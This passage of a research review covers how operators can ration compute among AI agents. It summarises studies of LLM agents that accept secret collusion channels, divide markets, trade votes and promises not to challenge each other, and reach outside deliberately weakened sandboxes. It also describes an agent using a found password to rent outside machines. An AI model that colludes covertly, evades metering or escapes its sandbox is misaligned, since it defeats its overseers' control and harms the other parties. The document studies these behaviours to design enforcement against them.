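Agents in the previous experiment had no choice about receiving a private channel. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether agents choose to have one. Four agents play either Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and challenge each other's claims, or Cleanup, in which they gather apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

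One agent is offered either a private channel or strategic hints to share with a partner of its choice, and is told that the advantage is secret and unfair to the other players. The agent can refuse without penalty, and the alliance begins only if the partner also agrees.

Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the offers. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. Claude's refusals also blocked alliances that other models tried to form. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer but nearly always chose Claude as their partner, so only 3% and 5% of their offers, respectively, led to an alliance.

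Some changes to the instructions reduced acceptance:

- **Raising ethical concerns:** All eight larger models then accepted 16% of offers or fewer. Three of the four small models still accepted between 55% and 100%.
- **Removing the instruction to maximise points and survival:** GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the private channel, and ten models behaved much as before.

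Refusals also depended on how the offer was worded. When it described the same private access neutrally, the two models that had always refused accepted 49% to 100% of the time. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

An agent could have harmless uses for a neutrally described channel, so accepting one is not clear evidence of bad intent. But the two models were not accepting tools indiscriminately, since they accepted ordinary analysis and guidance tools only 0–37% of the time under the same neutral wording.

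Four small models then played the games with these tools. In Liar's Bar, allies with the private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98% without it, and their average score tripled. About 74% of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The hints told allies to spare each other, so the private-channel games are better evidence of what agents do on their own. These games used only three random seeds, though, and more capable models might play differently.

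The scarce resources were points in one game and apples in the other, and the agents had no budgets. A ban on transfers would not have prevented a promise not to challenge an ally, because the promise moves nothing between accounts. Such a promise is a favour, much like B staying out of the auction on a day that C wants.

### Written bans and enforced sanctions

An operator could simply write a transfer ban into the agents' instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this would be a mistake. It compares written and enforced rules in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. If the firms together produce *Q* units of a product, its price is

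*P* = α − *Q*/β,

where α is the price at which demand disappears and a larger β means that extra output lowers the price less.

Two agents run competing firms that can both make two products. They can't exchange messages, but each sees past prices, quantities, profits and market shares. They can collude by each concentrating on a different product, so that both face little competition.

The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated sales of each product became. They compared the results with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the benchmark for firms that don't collude, and graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

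The written rules were instructions to the agents not to collude or divide the market. With the enforced rules, software monitored the market and issued warnings, fines of 35–100% of a round's profit and, as a last resort, temporary suspensions.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
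| Average grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforced sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. If *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected cost of that sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, sanctions deter collusion when

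*pS* ≥ Δπ.

If colluding brings in an extra $300 and leads to a sanction half the time, the sanction *S* has to be at least $600 to cancel the expected gain. A written ban with no penalty leaves *S* at zero. A ledger that blocks transfers is stronger than a ban with or without a penalty, because an agent can't gain by attempting a transfer.

The improvement may be smaller than the table suggests. The software checked for specialisation and concentrated sales, which the researchers also used to grade collusion, and firms were instructed in its notices to diversify. Some of the improvement may therefore come from firms learning to score better on the measure without colluding less. Their profits fell by 16%, but fines could account for some of that, so it isn't clear how much buyers gained.

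The scarce resource in this market was customers' demand. The agents had no credits, but each firm could produce at most 100 units a round and could neither save unused capacity nor give it to its rival. This limit was effectively a non-transferable budget that expired every round, but half the runs without rules still ended in severe collusion. The firms profited by avoiding competition with each other, which required no savings or transfers.

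Mixing models didn't help either. Without rules, mixed pairs averaged a grade of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for same-model pairs. Operators therefore shouldn't count on a variety of models to prevent this kind of collusion.

### What agents do without a currency

If a transfer ban pushes agents into trading favours, the damage depends on how well they can organise the trades. Rohit and Imas tested how agents trade without money in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* Each agent started with one good, wanted another and could take one action per round. Direct swaps often fail. For example, if A wants B's good, B wants C's and C wants A's, no two of them can make a swap that satisfies both.

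Very small groups succeeded, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%. A central planner helped slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs helped less than the researchers expected, and agents never came to use the IOUs as currency. When the researchers added an exchange where agents could buy and sell for money, every trade succeeded.

The scarce resource was the particular good each agent wanted, and agents had no budgets until the exchange opened. A ban on transferring credits would not have affected barter, but a ban on passing goods would have ended it. The experiment suggests that large coalitions would find it hard to replace transfers with favours, which would help an operator. But it gives little reason to expect the same difficulty for B and C, because two allies that regularly need each other's help can trade favours instead of credits.

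In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave agents something closer to a budget. Each simulated world had six agents. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 for each call to the language model. Agents that ran out of energy dropped out. They could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three were available each day, and they could freely give energy to each other. Because the daily loss stays at 3 however much an agent holds, it drains savings but doesn't cap them as proportional decay does.

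In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, about 14% of what they earned. At least 32 of these let an agent that was short of energy cover its next daily charge. A ban on transfers would have blocked those as well as any harmful ones.

The researchers then ran four worlds in which agents could still transfer energy but no longer needed it to keep going. The agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where they needed energy. But they still competed for the puzzles, which an elected agent assigned. They made 36 promises of access to them and traded votes for access five times.

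Transfers were still possible but had become pointless, so this wasn't a test of a transfer ban. It does suggest that agents will bargain with whatever else is valuable. A ban on moving energy would not have stopped them from trading votes, but having the system assign the puzzles might have. Agents made ten promises of access and three trades of votes for access in the six main worlds where the elected agent assigned the puzzles, and none of either in the six where the system assigned them at random. The cluster's operator should therefore run the auction itself.

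### The missing experiment

Searches of the preprint archive arXiv turned up no experiment that varies how fast language-model agents' budgets decay or whether the agents can transfer them, though one may exist elsewhere. *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency* (2026) simulates money that loses value, but its agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models. *The Energy Society* (2026) cuts the number of jobs available to language-model agents from 12 to 6 a round. Two of its five agents handled hard jobs better as a result.

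The sanctions in *Institutional AI* included credits that firms earned for good behaviour and could spend to reduce a fine. The credits expired, and each firm could hold at most three. The software granted only 30 credits in 90 runs, and firms used 24 of them, so there was little opportunity to hoard. The researchers tried different credit settings in a pilot but do not report how the settings compared.

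The smallest experiment that would fill the gap would have four versions, combining two decay rates with transfers either allowed or banned. It could use the cluster auction, with its usual three agents and weekly budgets. All three agents would have small jobs in most weeks, and C would also have one job that needs the cluster for seven days in a row. B and C would have a private channel, which the researchers would record.

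Decay rates of zero and 13% a week would make a good comparison, because 13% is just enough to stop one agent from saving 77 credits. The table shows the earliest week in which C could win all seven days at 11 credits each, assuming A has only that week's 10 credits and the agents saving for the job buy nothing else.

| Rules | C alone | C with B's help |
|---|---|---|
| No decay, transfers on | Week 8 | Week 4 |
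| No decay, transfers off | Week 8 | Week 5 |
| 13% decay, transfers on | Never | Week 5 |
| 13% decay, transfers off | Never | Week 7 |

If agents respond to these incentives, decay should reduce individual saving but make pooling more common, and the transfer ban should only delay pooling by a week or two. If they mostly talk about colluding without following through, as in *COLOSSEUM*, pooling would be rare in all four versions.

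The researchers could measure hoarding as the share of an agent's available credits that it leaves unspent each week and could not use for any job on its list. They would write the lists, so they could calculate this share. It would be a better measure than average balances, which decay shrinks even if agents behave as before. The researchers should also count the days that agents buy and leave idle.

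The researchers could measure covert pooling by recording which job ran on each day. They would count the days that B bought for C's jobs, or C for B's, without telling A, and any undisclosed transfers of credits. Agreements not to bid leave no purchase to trace, but the coalition advantage from *COLOSSEUM* could help reveal them. The researchers should also record how often C completes its seven-day job without help, to show how much decay hinders an honest agent.

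Each run should last at least 26 simulated weeks, so that agents have time to save for a large job more than once. Regmi and colleagues found that agents' wealth rankings hardly changed over two simulated weeks (a correlation of 0.96 between start and finish) but changed more over 12 weeks (0.83). Their results also depended on the language model, so the experiment should include at least two models. With 40 runs of each version per model, there would be about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in pooling from half the runs to a fifth. That makes 320 runs with two models, which should be affordable, since all the experiments in *COLOSSEUM* together cost about $2,000.

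In the cluster experiment, the researchers could announce the decay rate in some runs and apply it without comment in others, to test whether agents respond to the decay rule itself or only to having fewer credits. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which all the coding agents had the same enforced spending cap but what they were told about their budgets varied at random.

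They should also check whether decay makes agents less honest, since agents would run short of credits more often. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) finds that, in simulated commerce, the odds of an agent sending a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. The link was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when other language models judged the messages.

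## How budgets are enforced on AI agents

Written budgets have a similar weakness to written bans on collusion. Language models often overrun a limit that exists only in their instructions, especially a tight one. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) calls such instructions soft enforcement. Under hard enforcement, separate software tracks what an agent consumes and stops it at the limit, whether or not the agent cooperates.

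Hard enforcement starts with a ledger that the agents cannot write to. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tamper-proof, cryptographically secured ledgers, with AI overseers that can pause suspicious transactions and human experts for the hardest cases. Such ledgers suit an economy whose members don't trust any single record-keeper. An operator that owns the whole cluster can use an ordinary database, as long as no agent has permission to change it. The power to issue credits needs the same protection, because an agent that helps run the cluster could otherwise issue itself more.

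### Checking the price before the purchase

Ye and Tan report that in late 2025, two agents in a four-agent research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The engineers found out when they received a bill for $47,000. Their system had no spending limit, and nobody was watching the costs.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed overruns of this kind. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent-software projects for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. In 63 of these, users described an actual overrun. Most of the rest were requests for missing spending controls or developers' admissions that they were missing. A second coder classified the reports independently and largely agreed with him. The catalogue shows that overruns keep happening in unrelated projects, but not how common they are, because Khan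 chose projects partly for having such problems.

The most common cause, in 27 of the 110 reports, was an agent that kept retrying a failed step. In 22, the software reported costs wrongly or not at all. Other causes included prompts that grew with every step (13), software with no option to set a spending limit (12) and sub-agents that spent from the same budget at once (11). These counts are rough because the two coders agreed only moderately on the causes.

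Khan then gave an agent a task that made it retry repeatedly, with a limit of two cents. He tried five existing set-ups. Three limited the number of steps, which is a poor substitute for limiting spending because some steps cost far more than others. The other two tracked spending but checked the total only after each call to the language model. All five overspent in all 30 runs. Khan's own software estimated the most each call could cost, blocked any call that might exceed the remaining budget, and never overspent.

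Khan had turned off most of the randomness in the model's output, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and are closer to one observation than to thirty. But his software also stayed within its limit in 160 more varied runs. The timing of the check seems to be what matters. A four-line counter that used the same estimates did equally well for a single agent, and so did Agent Contracts when every call went through an advance check.

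Checking a budget in advance requires an estimate, because nobody knows exactly what a call will cost until it ends. Khan's default estimates set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average. At that ratio, an agent with 10 credits could start a job only if its actual cost was about 1.6 credits or less. More accurate estimates added one to two seconds to each call. Advance checks are also unreliable for models that reason at length before answering, since providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output does not cover.

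Decay creates a loophole that doesn't arise in Khan's software. If credits set aside for a job are exempt from decay, an agent can protect its savings by setting aside far more than the job needs and collecting the refund later. The operator should therefore refund only what the unused credits would have been worth had they stayed in the account. If credits decay by 10% a week, 50 unused credits would come back as 33 after four weeks.

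### Several agents, one budget

Even checking the budget in advance fails if several agents do it at the same moment. Khan tested this with three sub-agents that each had to set aside 31 thousandths of a cent for a call that actually cost 23.

| How the sub-agents held the budget | Total budget | Sub-agents that ran | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, simultaneous checks | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared, one check at a time | 60 | 1 | 23 |
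| Split equally | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Split equally | 100 | 3 | 69 |

In all 30 runs in the first row, the three sub-agents each saw 60 units and started before any of them had paid. Making them check one at a time or giving each its own share prevented this. But splitting the 60 units left each sub-agent with 20, too little to start, so none of the budget was spent.

### Agents that create other agents

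A conservation rule in Agent Contracts covers agents that delegate work. If a parent agent has a budget *R* and gives its sub-agents budgets *R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ *R*.

The rule applies at every level, so a sub-agent that creates its own sub-agents can divide only the budget it received. Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10–15% of a budget for unexpected needs.

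Suppose a parent has 100 credits, holds back 10 and gives three sub-agents 30 each. The first spends 18 and returns 12, which brings the reserve to 22. The second needs 45, so the parent gives it another 15. The third spends its 30. Together they spend 93 credits, leaving 7. The parent cannot increase the 100-credit total by creating more sub-agents.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research tasks, each shared among three agents, and the allocations never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens (the units of text providers charge for) used 56,000 before the software stopped it. If a sub-agent in the example overspent by the same proportion, it would use 42 credits instead of 30. The three could then spend 102 between them even though their allocations obeyed the rule, so conservation also needs the advance check.

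Tighter limits may also reduce quality. On 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan's budgeted agents used 90% fewer tokens than agents without a budget, but solved 53% of the problems compared with 60%. The difference in success could be due to chance. The budgeted agents were also allowed half as many rounds of revision, so the budget alone doesn't explain their lower token use.

### Is delegation a transfer?

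A literal ban on transfers would forbid delegation, because delegation moves credits from one account to another. But the ban is meant to stop agents from combining separate budgets, and a parent agent that divides its own budget among new sub-agents doesn't do that.

Hiring an existing agent is different because that agent may already hold credits. If agent B hires agent C and gives it 10 credits, C can add them to its own 10 and outbid A. The conservation rule permits this because it only prevents B from delegating more than it has.

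An operator can allow hiring by putting the 10 credits in a separate account that C can use only for B's job. C must not combine that account with its own in one bid, and any unspent credits go back to B. "B's job" could still really be C's, so the operator also needs the limits on each job that make it harder for one agent to buy on another's behalf.

In what Ye and Tan call "budget pooling", unspent credits go into a shared reserve, so efficient agents leave more for the others. This is harmless among sub-agents of one parent, but if two agents with separate owners shared a reserve, one could pass credits to the other by leaving them unspent.

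Agents must not be able to avoid decay by delegating credits to sub-agents. Credits in a sub-agent's account should decay at the usual rate, and credits with a fixed expiry date should keep that date when they are delegated. Sub-agents should receive no weekly income of their own, because an agent could otherwise create them to collect extra credits, as it could with duplicate accounts.

### One budget per identity

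These rules assume that the operator knows which accounts have the same owner. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the registers that identify people and companies. They discuss the option of registering every agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for it, but warn that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not have foreseen. This matters less for rationing, because the operator only has to know whose budget an agent is spending.

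Identifiers that anyone can create are no use for enforcing budgets, because one owner can create thousands. Tomašev and colleagues describe one such type, convenient for temporary agents, which an agent can derive from a cryptographic key without registering anywhere. Where each person is entitled to one share, they suggest requiring proof that a unique human controls the account, for example through an iris scan.

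In *Governing the Agent-to-Agent Economy of Trust via Progressive Decentralization*, Chaffer (2025) proposes binding non-transferable tokens to individual AI agents. Each token would be linked to a hash, a short code computed from the agent's hardware, software and patterns of behaviour. Agents would deposit tokens before doing risky work and lose some for misconduct. To discourage hoarding, idle tokens would gradually lose influence over how the system is governed. There would also be a limit on how many tokens one agent could use in governance.

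These tokens record reputation and can't buy computing time, but a budget bound to an agent in the same way would have the same problems. Two copies of an agent have identical software, so only their hardware and later behaviour distinguish them. But if hardware is part of the identity, an honest agent loses its budget when its operator moves it to another machine. Retraining changes the software and probably the behaviour, and with an ordinary hash even a tiny change produces a completely different code. Chaffer's proposal includes compulsory retraining after serious misconduct, so it would need a way to recognise the retrained agent as the offender.

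Chaffer also lets agents lease their tokens. A logistics agent could lease its safety certificate to a fleet of delivery vehicles for a fee, while remaining liable for what the fleet does. The fleet can then use the token without owning it. If B could lease its credits to C in this way, the transfer ban would achieve nothing.

The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiment. For a cluster, attaching the budget to the agent's owner or to a project seems simpler. The operator can then copy, move or retrain agents without changing their total spending limit.

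### A design that needs agents to get rich

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses virtual money for a different purpose, to find out which agents are useful. Its agents all run on the same language model but have different instructions. At each step of a task, the agents whose instructions fit the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that acts last collects the reward for the result, so money flows back to the earlier agents that helped.

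Every agent also pays a flat rent. Agents that run out of money disappear, and the system regularly makes modified copies of the richest. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the societies had 10 to 17 agents. On mathematics problems, the best run improved from 16% correct to 57%, but the average across runs was 44%. A single agent on the same model that could attempt whole problems got 52%. A later design of the same kind looks more efficient. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports that it was more accurate than a language model instructed to assign the work, for a similar amount of computation.

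A transfer ban would break this economy, because agents learn their worth from what other agents pay them. Hoarding is also less of a threat here than on the cluster. Each agent's bid is fixed when it joins, so a rich agent can't use its savings to outbid a poor one.

Decay would mainly shorten the system's record of which agents had been useful. The nearest evidence is a test in which Qi and colleagues multiplied the rent by ten. Average accuracy fell from 43.9% to 41.8%, and the best run fell from 57% to 47%. The comparison is rough because rent takes the same amount from every agent, while decay takes most from agents with the largest budgets.

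Decay would probably most affect specialists that are rarely needed. Suppose an agent has 100 credits, pays 1 credit of rent per period and gets no work. It lasts 100 periods without decay, but only about 23 if it also loses 10% of its balance each period. If a problem that only this agent can solve comes up every 50 periods, decay removes the agent before it is needed.

However, wealth is not a perfect sign of usefulness. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that payments within a group of colluding agents cancel out, so the group can survive, and even form a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money overall to the rest of the system.

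### A budget limits only what it meters

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a useful agent economy could ever be completely sealed. Agents have to deal with people, businesses and other software to get anything done, and each of these connections is a possible way around the budget.

If A has spent its 10 credits but finds a password for a commercial cloud service in a file on the cluster, it can rent machines there and keep working. The operator's ledger still shows a balance of zero, and neither decay nor the transfer ban stops A.

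Current models sometimes take such opportunities. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to restrict what an agent can reach. The sandboxes were deliberately weakened, and something useful was placed outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and simple precautions reduced this rate by up to 96%. The scenarios were meant to be tempting, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. A tight budget could increase the temptation, though, because an agent without credits has more to gain from outside resources.

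An operator can reduce the problem by metering more resources. Agent Contracts can set separate limits on tokens, web searches, calls to other software, time and money, and stops the agent when it reaches any one of them. Khan also recommends spending limits set by the cloud or model provider, which an agent's own code can't bypass. These limits would still apply if A found the password. They are usually too coarse to divide a budget among individual agents, so the operator also needs the ledger.

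### Choices for the operator

The decay rate should depend on the largest job an agent ought to be able to save for alone. At about 23% a week, B and C could no longer take over the cluster together, but an honest agent would need six weeks instead of four to save the 33 credits for a three-day job. If three-day jobs are common, a lower rate combined with a limit on each job's computing time is probably better.

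The simplest way to reissue credits is to destroy those that decay and pay each owner a fixed weekly income. This makes the total easy to audit, since three owners should receive exactly 30 credits a week between them. A retrained or replacement agent should take over the existing balance and get no new grant.

Prices are harder to set, because AI agents may be poor at discovering them. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated classic market experiments with language models in place of people (*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, 2026). Prices approached equilibrium more slowly or not at all, and the markets allocated goods less efficiently. Both buyers and sellers made offers in those markets, whereas the cluster has a single seller, so the result may not carry over. But Qi and colleagues found that fixed bids worked better than bids chosen by language models. An operator could instead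 post a price for each day and adjust it weekly according to demand. The operator would then need a lottery, or a limit on days per agent, for days that too many agents want.

Large jobs need an exception under almost any useful decay rate. For C's seven-day training run, the operator could approve a separate budget of 77 credits that C can spend only on that run and that expires when the run ends. C then wouldn't have to save credits or find a partner. But somebody would have to judge whether the run deserves the credits, which is the kind of decision the auction was supposed to replace.

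The operator also has to decide who may see the ledger. Public balances help honest agents check that the auction is fair, but they also help allies track favours. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent show it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. On a cluster with one operator, which knows every balance anyway, it should be enough to show each agent its own account and let an independent auditor see them all. The auditor should not be an agent that bids for computing time, or a copy of one.
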